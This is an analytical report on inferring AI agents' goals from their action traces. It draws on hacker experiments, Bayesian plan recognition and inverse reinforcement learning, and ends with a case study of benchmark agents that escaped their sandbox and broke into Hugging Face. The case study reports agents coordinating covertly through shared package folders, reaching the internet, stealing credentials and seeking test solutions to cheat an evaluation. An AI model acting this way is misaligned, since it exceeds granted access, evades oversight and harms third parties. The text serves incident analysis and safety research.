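Newer experiments examine how attackers think. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) calls this a young field and describes how a US intelligence research programme began to give attackers psychological questionnaires. In GAMBiT, the largest of that programme's experiments covered here, 61 skilled hackers each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal valuable data from a simulated small business. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the three groups worked on a network with planted files, accounts and credentials, each meant to trigger a particular bias in reasoning.

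Every participant was told to steal data, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how often people who want to take something pass up a chance to do so. The table shows four of the planted items.

| Planted item | Reached it | Interacted with it | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy | 18 | 10 | 8 (44%) |
| Files with eye-catching names | 10 | 6 | 4 (40%) |
| Fake administrator accounts | 13 | 9 | 4 (31%) |
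| Note offering credentials | 17 | 12 | 5 (29%) |

These figures limit how much an analyst can infer from non-use. Intruders who wanted to steal data left the note alone 29% of the time. Even if intruders with no interest in credentials always left it alone, seeing someone ignore the note would multiply the odds that they were not interested by at most 1/0.29, or about 3.4. That is useful evidence, but a moderately strong clue pointing the other way would cancel it out.

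The numbers are small and the categories are loose. "Reached it" means that a participant got far enough into the network to encounter the item, but some of them may not have noticed it. Excluding those people would raise the ratio. Participants could also interact with an item without using it, so the ratio would be lower if only use counted.

Beltz and colleagues' explanation of why participants behaved as they did is less well supported. Experts decided beforehand which choices counted as biased. For example, the note offered a quick but risky route through the credentials and a slower, more reliable attack. The experts treated immediate use of the credentials as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, reasoning that the slow route would feel like losing time. But a separate computer model in the same project assumed that loss-averse attackers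 prefer less risky actions, which conflicts with the experts' interpretation.

The planted items distracted participants. In the second experiment, people whose network contained the items aimed 50% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 68% for people whose network did not. This doesn't show that the items worked through the biases they were named after. The fake administrator accounts, for instance, produced no significant change in how often people interacted with administrator accounts.

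GAMBiT did collect better evidence about motives than these labels. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes the released data, which include keystrokes, participants' own notes, and hourly questionnaires about the techniques they had intended to use and had actually used. In later rounds, the questionnaires also asked about their reasoning. Researchers could give analysts only the keystrokes, ask what each participant was trying to do in a given hour, and score the answers against the questionnaires. Self-reports can be wrong, as the Tularosa participants showed, but participants who recorded their intentions every hour had less time to forget them or revise them in hindsight.

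### Tests of criminal profiling

Criminal profiling has been tested in this way, because guesses about an offender can be checked against the facts once the police have caught them. A profiler tries to work out what an unknown offender is like from how they committed the crime. This assumes that people who commit a crime in similar ways are also similar in other respects, such as age or background.

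Mokros and Alison (2002), in *Is Offender Profiling Possible?*, tested whether offenders who behave alike are also alike in other ways. They studied 100 British men who had raped strangers, and compared the men's similarity in 28 kinds of behaviour during the crime with their similarity in age, social background and criminal record. Men who had behaved alike were no more alike in these other respects than men who had behaved differently.

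Snook, Eastwood and colleagues (2007) reviewed the wider evidence in *Taking Stock of Criminal Profiling*, including experiments that asked profilers and other people to predict an offender's characteristics from case material. Profilers and experienced investigators together did only marginally better than the comparison groups overall, and no better on specific matters such as the offender's physical attributes or habits. People who called themselves profilers did outperform the others when analysed separately. However, there were few such experiments, and the reviewers thought their methods were weak.

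Case linkage, a related technique, has a better record. It uses behaviour to judge whether the same person committed several crimes, without trying to describe that person. Fox and Farrington (2018) reviewed 40 years of research in *What Have We Learned from Offender Profiling?* and found case linkage moderately to strongly accurate.

Profilers mostly infer traits, whereas the question about an intruder or an agent is usually about goals, so the failures of profiling don't show that goals can't be inferred. A burglar's goal is often obvious even when the crime gives no clue to the burglar's age. But those failures are a reason for caution, because an analyst who recognises someone's work by its consistency, as Lockheed Martin's analysts did with the three malicious emails, may still be wrong about what the behaviour means.

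### From people to AI agents

Some of these findings should apply to agents with little change. A specific search is better evidence of a goal than a login or an opened file. Failing to use what was found is weak evidence of indifference, because even people told to steal leave a good deal alone. An agent may leave things alone for different reasons than a person would, but the same reasoning applies.

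Human intruders generally have more reason than AI agents to avoid looking at things they have no use for. A hijacker who spends three minutes on one mailbox can't spend them on another, and every extra command gives a human intruder another chance of being caught. Suppose that a human intruder who wants credentials opens a key file nine times in ten, and one who doesn't opens it once in ten. Opening the file then has a likelihood ratio of nine. An agent can open another file in a moment, so an agent with no use for the key might still open it six times in ten. If agents that want credentials also open it nine times in ten, the ratio falls to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst used to human intruders could read too much into an agent's browsing. The difference between humans and agents should narrow when an agent is close to a limit on steps or cost, because extra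 looking then uses up steps or money it needs.

Human intruders already divide their work, as the password-guessing machines did, and agents can do this more easily because a developer can run many copies at once. If the copies share a folder or exchange messages, one may find a credential and another may use it, so the analyst has to read their traces together. Copies also share habits, so repeated behavior is weaker evidence than it would be among separate people. Similarly, the script that appeared 1,457 times on the honeypots should not be counted as 1,457 independent decisions to attack.

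Agents also don't fit the division between people and bots. In Barron and Nikiforakis's experiment, people responded to what they found and bots followed a script, but an agent is a program that responds to what it finds. Their rules classified a session as human if any gap between keystrokes was longer than a tenth of a second. An agent might therefore be classified as human, since a language model can easily pause for longer than that between commands.

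Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for such visitors in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, using a modified version of the same honeypot software. They hid instructions in the server's responses that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would not, and measured how quickly each visitor replied. Among more than eight million attacks, they found eight possible AI agents. Their method can help show that a visitor is an agent, but like the older honeypots, it doesn't reveal what the agent was there to do.

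An agent's trace is easier to interpret than a human intruder's in one respect, because the analyst can usually tell what information the model had. A person can open an email without reading it, but when an agent opens a file with an ordinary tool, the contents usually go straight into the text the model processes next. The exception is when the agent uses a script that handles the file without displaying it.

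Training may also give agents a habit of searching everywhere, which few human intruders have. Developers often train and test models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which hackers search a system for hidden pieces of text called flags. A flag could be anywhere, so the exercises reward looking everywhere. The Tularosa study deliberately left flags out because its designers expected them to change the participants' motivation and behaviour. A professional can stop thinking about flags when the exercise ends, but a model that has been rewarded thousands of times for opening every file may keep doing so when asked to repair a test. The agent in the grid world similarly still responded to a key after the door had gone.

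To test whether hacking exercises have this effect on current agents, a developer could give the same ordinary tasks, with nothing worth stealing, to a model before and after such training and compare how many unrelated files it opens. If it opened many more after training, an analyst would have to allow for that habit before treating an opened key file as a sign that the agent wanted the key.

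## How can a goal be calculated from a record of actions, and when is the answer not unique?

To calculate an agent's goal from its trace, an analyst needs to know how common each candidate goal is and how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this one did. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the analyst gives a goal before seeing the trace. Base rates, which Heuer's method leaves out, enter the calculation here. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the recorded actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the probability of that goal given the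 trace.

The theorem works equally well for the three explanations in the deployment-key case, because it only requires that the possibilities exclude one another and cover everything worth considering.

### The deployment key in numbers

Suppose an analyst expects that an agent repairing a test will seek a stronger credential in 10% of runs, in 40% will explore the project to learn what is there, and in the other 50% will touch unrelated files only through broad searches. Suppose the trace now also records that, after reading the key, the agent sent it to the server to check that it was valid and did nothing else with it. All the figures in the table are invented.

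| | Instrumental | Exploratory | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of opening the file | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Posterior after opening | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Chance of then checking the key | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after the check | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Chance of then leaving the key unused | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Posterior after non-use | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

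For the opened file, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.09, 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.39, so the posterior for the first explanation is 0.09 / 0.39 = 0.23. This posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. Opening the file favours the instrumental explanation, but exploration remains the most probable because its prior was much higher. The check changes the probabilities more. An agent that wants a credential is 3.5 times as likely to make it as one that is looking around, and 70 times as likely as one that printed the key by accident.

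Leaving the key unused then reverses the order of the explanations. The 0.30 is close to the 29% of hackers in GAMBiT who left the planted note alone. But this step assumes that the agent had a real opportunity to use the key, for instance because the server kept refusing the agent's own login. If the run hit its step limit straight after the check, every agent would have left the key unused, whatever it wanted. The chance of non-use would then be 1 in every column, and the instrumental explanation would stay at 0.61. An analyst who thinks these two situations are equally likely would average the chances of non-use and get 0.51 for the instrumental explanation.

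Each likelihood also depends on what the agent has already done. The 0.20, for example, is the chance that an exploring agent checks a key it has just read. If the agent learned in training to habitually test any credential it sees, that chance might be 0.60, and the instrumental posterior after the check would be 0.34 instead of 0.61.

The priors matter at least as much. The next table keeps the original likelihoods and changes only the starting point.

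| Prior (instrumental, exploratory, incidental) | Instrumental after the check | Instrumental after non-use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| One third each | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Together, the opened file, the check and the non-use multiply the odds of the instrumental explanation over the exploratory one by about two. Two analysts who agree on every likelihood could still reach posteriors of 4% and 66% because their priors differ. Reporting only a posterior hides the prior, which is the weakest part of the calculation. It would be more honest to report the factor of two and let readers apply it to their own prior odds.

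### Deriving the likelihoods

Analysts don't have to invent the likelihoods. They can derive them from an assumption about how agents choose, and the usual one is that agents are noisily rational. A noisily rational agent tends to take the action that serves its goal best, sometimes takes a slightly worse one, and rarely takes a much worse one. In symbols:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,b))

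Here s is the state (the agent's current situation), a is the action it takes and g is its goal. Q(s,a) measures how well the agent can expect to do on that goal if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, which makes every value positive. The sum Σ runs over every action b the agent could have taken, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action.

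Suppose an agent that wants a credential needs four steps to get it if it opens the key file, or six if it searches the documentation. If each step has a reward of −1, the Q values are −4 and −6. With β = 1, the agent opens the key file with probability 0.88. An agent with no use for the key would waste one step by opening the file instead of continuing its task, so it opens the file with probability 0.27. Opening the file therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favor of the agent wanting the credential.

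If the penalty per step is a tenth as large, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.48, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Dividing β by ten instead would have the same effect, since the formula contains only the product of β and Q. An agent's goal is therefore as hard to infer when looking carries little penalty as when the agent often makes mistakes.

### Do people infer goals this way?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether this calculation matches human judgement. The paper calls it inverse planning because it works back from actions to a goal. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving across a grid towards one of three marked destinations. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, in some versions with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each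 destination was. Across 99 animations, the best version of the model correlated with their average ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

The gap in the wall is a simple example of an unused opening. When the dot went around an unbroken wall, people rated destinations A and B about equally, because the route was close to the shortest path to both. When the dot took the same route past a gap that led straight to B, they rated B much lower, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Passing up an opening is evidence against a goal only if the agent could have used the opening and doing so would have served that goal.

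Baker and colleagues also compared different assumptions about goals. A model in which the alien kept one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, but the best model let the goal change along the way. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The correlation there was 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. If goals are fixed, an agent that checks the deployment key and then ignores it can only have acted on a whim or made a mistake, but if goals can change, it may have wanted the key only for a while.

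The correlation of 0.97 is only slightly higher than the 0.96 reached by a simple rule that considered only the dot's latest move. Better support comes from the animations in which the latest move fitted A and B equally well. People still favoured the destination that the earlier route suggested, which the simple rule couldn't explain.

The experiment measured agreement with people, who may be wrong about real agents. The model also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. An agent that opens a file with an unclear name doesn't know what is inside, so an analyst has to infer its beliefs as well as its goal. An agent that opened the key file because it wrongly expected to find test settings there may have the same final goal as one seeking a credential, and differ only in its beliefs.

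### Comparing the costs of plans

In a small maze a computer can work out Q for every square and every goal. A computer network has far too many states for this. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid the problem by asking an ordinary planning program for only two plans per goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cheapest that doesn't. The difference in cost gives the likelihood:

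P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)), where Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

O stands for the observed actions, G for the goal, and c for the lowest cost of a plan that reaches G, either with O or without it. Δ is the cost with O minus the cost without it. If the observed actions are a high-cost detour on the way to a goal, Δ is large and the goal becomes unlikely. If no plan can reach the goal without them, the cost without them is infinite and the likelihood of the actions given that goal is 1.

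In one of their examples, an agent walks across a grid with six possible destinations, where a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. After six moves, the shortest route to destination A that includes those moves has a length of about 11.2, and the shortest that avoids them has a length of about 8.1. For destination C, the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed walk has a probability of 0.04 if the agent is heading for A and 0.30 if it is heading for C, a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 in favor of C. The agent was actually taking a roundabout route to destination E, which did not stand out as the likely destination until about the eleventh step.

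Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on simulated intruders who might gain access to, vandalise or steal information from up to 20 servers. Each problem had about 15 possible goals. Given a tenth of the intruder's actions, about two steps, the method always ranked the true goal among the most likely, with an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. Given half the actions, it always ranked the true goal first with no ties.

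These results are much better than an analyst could expect from a real trace. The simulated intruders followed the shortest plans to their goals, so none of their steps were exploratory. The observer also had a complete list of possible goals, and both the observer and the intruders had full knowledge of the servers.

The method also handles side actions poorly. It compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed action with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and ignores how many other plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if four plans have equal cost and only one contains the observed action, their formula gives that action a probability of a half, when a quarter would be more natural. The error is larger in a folder with a hundred files that take almost no effort to open. An agent with no interest in any of them might open a few, but the formula would give it nearly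 an even chance of opening the key file. An analyst using the formula would therefore give too much credence to innocent explanations of the opened file.

### Hidden steps and several goals

Real intruders hide some of their actions and may have more than one goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) starts from a library of plans. In its example, a hacker who wants to steal data scans the system, breaks in, gains full control, copies the data and wipes the logs. A vandal scans, breaks in, changes a web page and wipes the logs. A third goal, gathering information, also begins with a scan.

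At any moment the hacker has a pending set, Geib and Goldman's term for the actions that earlier steps have made possible. The program works through the log, adds the hidden actions needed to explain it, and keeps every complete sequence that fits. Suppose the log shows a break-in and then deleted records, and the program allows for up to three hidden actions. A hidden scan must have come before the break-in, and another hidden action must have deleted the records, which leaves room for one more. Nine sequences fit, and theft and vandalism are equally likely because the same number of sequences supports each. If the log instead shows that someone gained full control and changed a web page, the hacker probably had both goals, because no single plan contains both actions.

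Pending sets help explain why an agent's failure to use something is evidence about its goals. Once an agent holds a working key, using it is in the pending set at every later step. Suppose an agent that wants access uses the key with probability 0.2 at each step. The chance that the key is still unused is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, after five steps, which is near the figure in the first table, and about 0.01 after 20 steps. At that point, the probability of the instrumental explanation falls to roughly 2%. So the analyst should count how many real chances the agent had to use the key. In a 2003 patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, Geib and Goldman describe software that infers from a user's actions that the user has given up on a plan.

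Hidden steps, such as a login buried inside a script, weaken this evidence. In the original example, if one in five uses of the key left no sign in the log, the final probability of the instrumental explanation would be 0.41 instead of 0.33.

Geib and Goldman assume that whatever appears in the log is true and in the right order. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer shows that this assumption is not always safe. Geib and Goldman's program also explains each action as part of some plan in the library, so, as with the Diamond Model's axiom, an analyst who wants to allow for incidental actions has to add that possibility by hand.

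### Why a look fits so many goals

Exploratory actions are especially hard to interpret because information is useful for almost any goal. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by getting the information before it chooses than by choosing without it.

Suppose an agent can repair the test by rewriting part of it, which takes ten steps. There is a 30% chance that an unlabelled file contains settings that allow a repair in four steps, but if the agent tries that repair and the settings aren't there, the job takes 20. Trying the short repair without looking takes 15.2 steps on average, so an agent that can't look should rewrite the test. An agent that looks first can use the short repair if the settings are there and rewrite the test otherwise, which takes 8.2 steps on average, not counting the look itself. Looking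 therefore saves an average of 1.8 steps, so if opening the file takes one step, the agent should open it.

Seven times in ten, that agent finds nothing helpful and makes no further use of the file. Opening it was still worthwhile, but the trace shows no apparent reason for doing so. The same calculation applies to an agent that wants to steal data and thinks the file might hold a password. Because an agent attempting a repair and an agent attempting theft both have reason to open the unlabelled file, the likelihood ratio of opening it is near one.

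What an agent does after opening a file distinguishes between its possible goals better than the act of opening it, because the same contents are useful for one goal and useless for another. The choice of file can also help. For example, a file called `deploy_key` is mainly worth opening for an agent that could use a deployment key.

### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

The calculations so far choose among a short list of goals that somebody wrote down. Inverse reinforcement learning starts without a list. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, and looks for the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour best. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. For an environment with finitely many states,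 an agent behaves optimally under a reward function R exactly when, for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, which is how it actually behaves. P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that the agent could not do better in any state by switching to another action.

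A great many reward functions satisfy this set of inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since it gives the agent no reason to prefer any behaviour to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate such cases from less troubling ones. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which they regard as a difference in units. The ambiguity is more serious when an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, because it may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way.

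Reward shaping is another source of ambiguity. It adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which behaviour is optimal. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 whenever the agent holds the deployment key and 0 otherwise. The agent then gains 4.5 for picking up the key, loses 0.5 for each further step it keeps the key, and loses 5 for discarding it. These rewards make the agent look as if it wants the key. But the discounted losses from keeping the key for ever add up to 4.5, and the loss from discarding it one step after pickup is also worth 4.5 when discounted. The losses cancel the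 gain either way, so the agent behaves as it would without the added rewards.

These are two descriptions of one goal for the purpose of predicting an optimal agent's behaviour, which answers Abel and Ho's question about representations of a goal in one case. But it also means that "the agent is rewarded for acquiring keys" can be true of a reward function without helping an analyst predict what the agent will do.

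The same mathematics applies to agents that are still learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of each action's value. For a broad range of ways of choosing actions, an observer could not tell the two learners apart by their behavior. An agent that picks up keys early on may therefore be getting a reward for them, or it may have started with a high estimate of their value. Such an initial estimate may also explain why the grid-world agent still responded to a useless key.

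Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity would remain if the observer had unlimited data. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, which shows only which actions are best. A noisily rational agent with a known β takes slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones, so its choices also show how much it prefers one action to another. Even then, the observer can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, or by moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

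Suppose the deployment key works half the time. One agent receives 10 when the key works and nothing when it fails, and another receives 10 when it fails and nothing when it works. Both expect 5 from trying the key, so if nothing else differs they behave identically. If the key starts to work nine times in ten, the first agent expects 9 and the second expects 1, so they may behave differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the chances in the new environment differ from those in the old one. The data then place no limit on how much the inferred reward function values an action there. The result is this strong partly because they let rewards depend on an action's outcome.

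They also show that data from a perfectly rational agent barely constrain its rewards in states it never visits. This applies when an agent never reaches a point where it could use a key, as in the run that ended right after the check.

Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the record leads to the same decision. A developer may not need to know why the agent opened a file to predict whether it will open the same file in the same project next week, but does need to know why if they plan to give it a different project with broader access.

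### Separating goals from irrationality

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, where p covers everything about how the agent pursues R, including its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into that policy.

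Different goals can produce the same policy, depending on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that opens the deployment key and leaves it unused may be choosing sensibly and have no need of the key. It may have no goal and simply behave this way. It may be rewarded for each thing it does and plan only one step ahead. Or it may have the opposite of the sensible agent's goal and always choose the action that serves its own goal worst.

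Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs come close to that limit, because a programmer can build each of them by adding a line or two to the policy. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases takes longer to write down. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also gives an agent with opposite wishes that behaves identically, and this adds almost no length.

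The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they think the argument fails only for unreasonable languages. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share such assumptions. It is much less clear whether these assumptions also apply to a language model.

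Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and the first table already relied on it. The 0.30 chance of leaving the key unused describes an agent that is fairly competent at getting what it wants. For a forgetful agent the chance might be 0.90, and the probability of the instrumental explanation would then end at 0.59. The trace doesn't determine which figure is right. The choice hardly matters for predicting this agent in familiar conditions, but it could matter a good deal for predicting a successor that has the same goals but is better at planning. The successor should also leave the key alone if the older agent had no use for it, but may use the key if the older agent only forgot that it had it.

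### Watching the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh offer a way to reduce the ambiguity. In their maze, an observer can move the walls so that y is no longer on the way to x, then see whether the agent detours to y. In another layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

An observer with complete control over the environment can provably recover a perfectly rational agent's reward function in few experiments. The observer first gives the agent choices between pairs of states and discards the state the agent rejects from each pair, until only the state with the highest reward remains. The same procedure finds the lowest. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Since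 one environment can contain many such choices at once, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each of these three searches takes about seven environments.

Nobody has that much control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged more than 5, when the highest reward was 10. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to reduce this error.

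The proof does not cover agents that don't care about anything, since they may behave like agents that do. It also assumes that reward depends only on the state an agent arrives in, which excludes the shaped reward for picking up a key. More importantly, it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if an agent's rationality is unknown, observing it in more environments may never be enough, because the observer could explain each new result by a new kind of mistake.

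Both conclusions can be right. Varied environments distinguish between goals once the observer has assumed how the agent plans, and interpreting any trace requires some such assumption. A developer can test an AI agent in many altered copies of a project. An explanation that needs the agent to make a different mistake in each copy soon stops being useful for predicting its behavior in the next one, which is a practical reason to drop the explanation even though the theorem doesn't rule it out.

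## How well did outsiders read the agents' aims in the Hugging Face intrusion?

Two groups tried to work out why agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff and other outsiders worked mainly from the traces the agents had left on the systems they attacked. In August, three investigators read the agents' messages and chains of thought at OpenAI. Both groups concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but they disagreed about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Comparing their conclusions gives a rough test of how well people can infer an agent's goals from the traces it leaves.

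### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a piece of software and a particular vulnerability in it. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, which it submits as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't allow the exploit.

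The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store they all shared. On 8 July, one agent decided its task was impossible. It had noticed it could create folders in Artifactory that other agents could see, so it created one whose name was a request for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used folder names to post messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

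Flaws in Artifactory let the agents reach the internet, where they took over someone else's sandbox on a cloud service and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's server return some of its own files, and by the afternoon another agent could run commands there. OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

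### What Hugging Face inferred

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the benchmark. It described more than 17,000 recorded events and a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", and said the attacker's software appeared to be built on a tool for security research. That was a good clue, but the company did not know which model was responsible and suggested no motive.

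OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own, and Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. It believed the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's reference solutions, and had broken in to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own".

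Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims of a break-in. While fighting the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox. They matched them with their own logs and used an AI model to decode most of the encrypted material. The recovered actions included submissions to the evaluation.

The best evidence of the agents' aim was what they took and what they left. They had collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. Thieves looking for anything valuable would have had many chances to take other customers' data, so this pattern is much more likely if the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark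 than if they were committing ordinary data theft.

The record of the agents' progress was less informative. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* labels each day's actions. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, labelled as the move into Hugging Face's clusters and network. Only the label for 13 July mentions exfiltration, and that day had 1,130 actions, or about 6% of the total. The agents also took data on earlier days, but most of the trace shows them gaining access, which they would have needed whatever they were looking for.

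Hugging Face also published its reading after OpenAI had offered a motive, so it was not a blind test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's 21 July announcement described models trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's staff may have reached the same conclusion from the logs alone, but their published account can't show that they did. A fairer test would give the 6,280 clusters to analysts who had never heard of the incident, ask them how likely each possible aim was, and compare their answers with the agents' transcripts.

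### Other outside readings

Elastic, which sells security software, applied the Diamond Model to the incident. It named OpenAI's evaluation models as the adversary and Hugging Face's production systems as the victim. OpenAI also counted as a victim, because the agents had broken out of its systems. The capability was the agents' techniques, from the malicious dataset to the theft of credentials, and the infrastructure was the public services and short-lived sandboxes they worked from.

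None of the four corners covers the agents' goal, and Elastic takes it from OpenAI's account. The six ATT&CK tactics Elastic lists, from initial access to command and control, don't identify a goal either.

Elastic's list of signs that an attacker is an AI agent is more useful here. The agents repeated actions that had already worked, and sometimes followed a skilled move with a malformed command. They also left benchmark-related strings in their searches, such as task identifiers and references to scores, which Elastic says reveal the agent's objective. An agent is much more likely to search for such strings under some goals than others, as with the search for "wire transfer" in a hijacked mailbox.

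Other outsiders examined what the agents had left in public. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items that agents had placed in public repositories, and concludes that they were apparently after the solution to the test. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agents labelled many of their command-and-control scripts "_c2" and describes this as typical of a capture-the-flag exercise. A criminal would have good reason to hide what a script was for, so the labels are evidence of an exercise rather than a crime, but they don't show what the agents wanted from the exercise.

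These readings largely agree, but they aren't independent, because most appeared after OpenAI's announcement. Some also made OpenAI's claim more specific. Crosley, in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the models had sought "secret information that could be used to cheat the evaluation". That could include details of the scorer as well as answers, but Crosley writes in the article's summary that the models wanted ExploitGym solutions.

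### What the agents wrote

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

They found that the agents had a way to get the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out that ExploitGym calculates each flag from details of the task and a secret value, and that the secret value had probably been left at its default. One agent extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. After that, agents could calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything.

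The agents thought they would fail if they submitted these calculated flags. Under their instructions, only the intended vulnerability counted, and after reading the ExploitGym paper they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, so a calculated flag would have passed.

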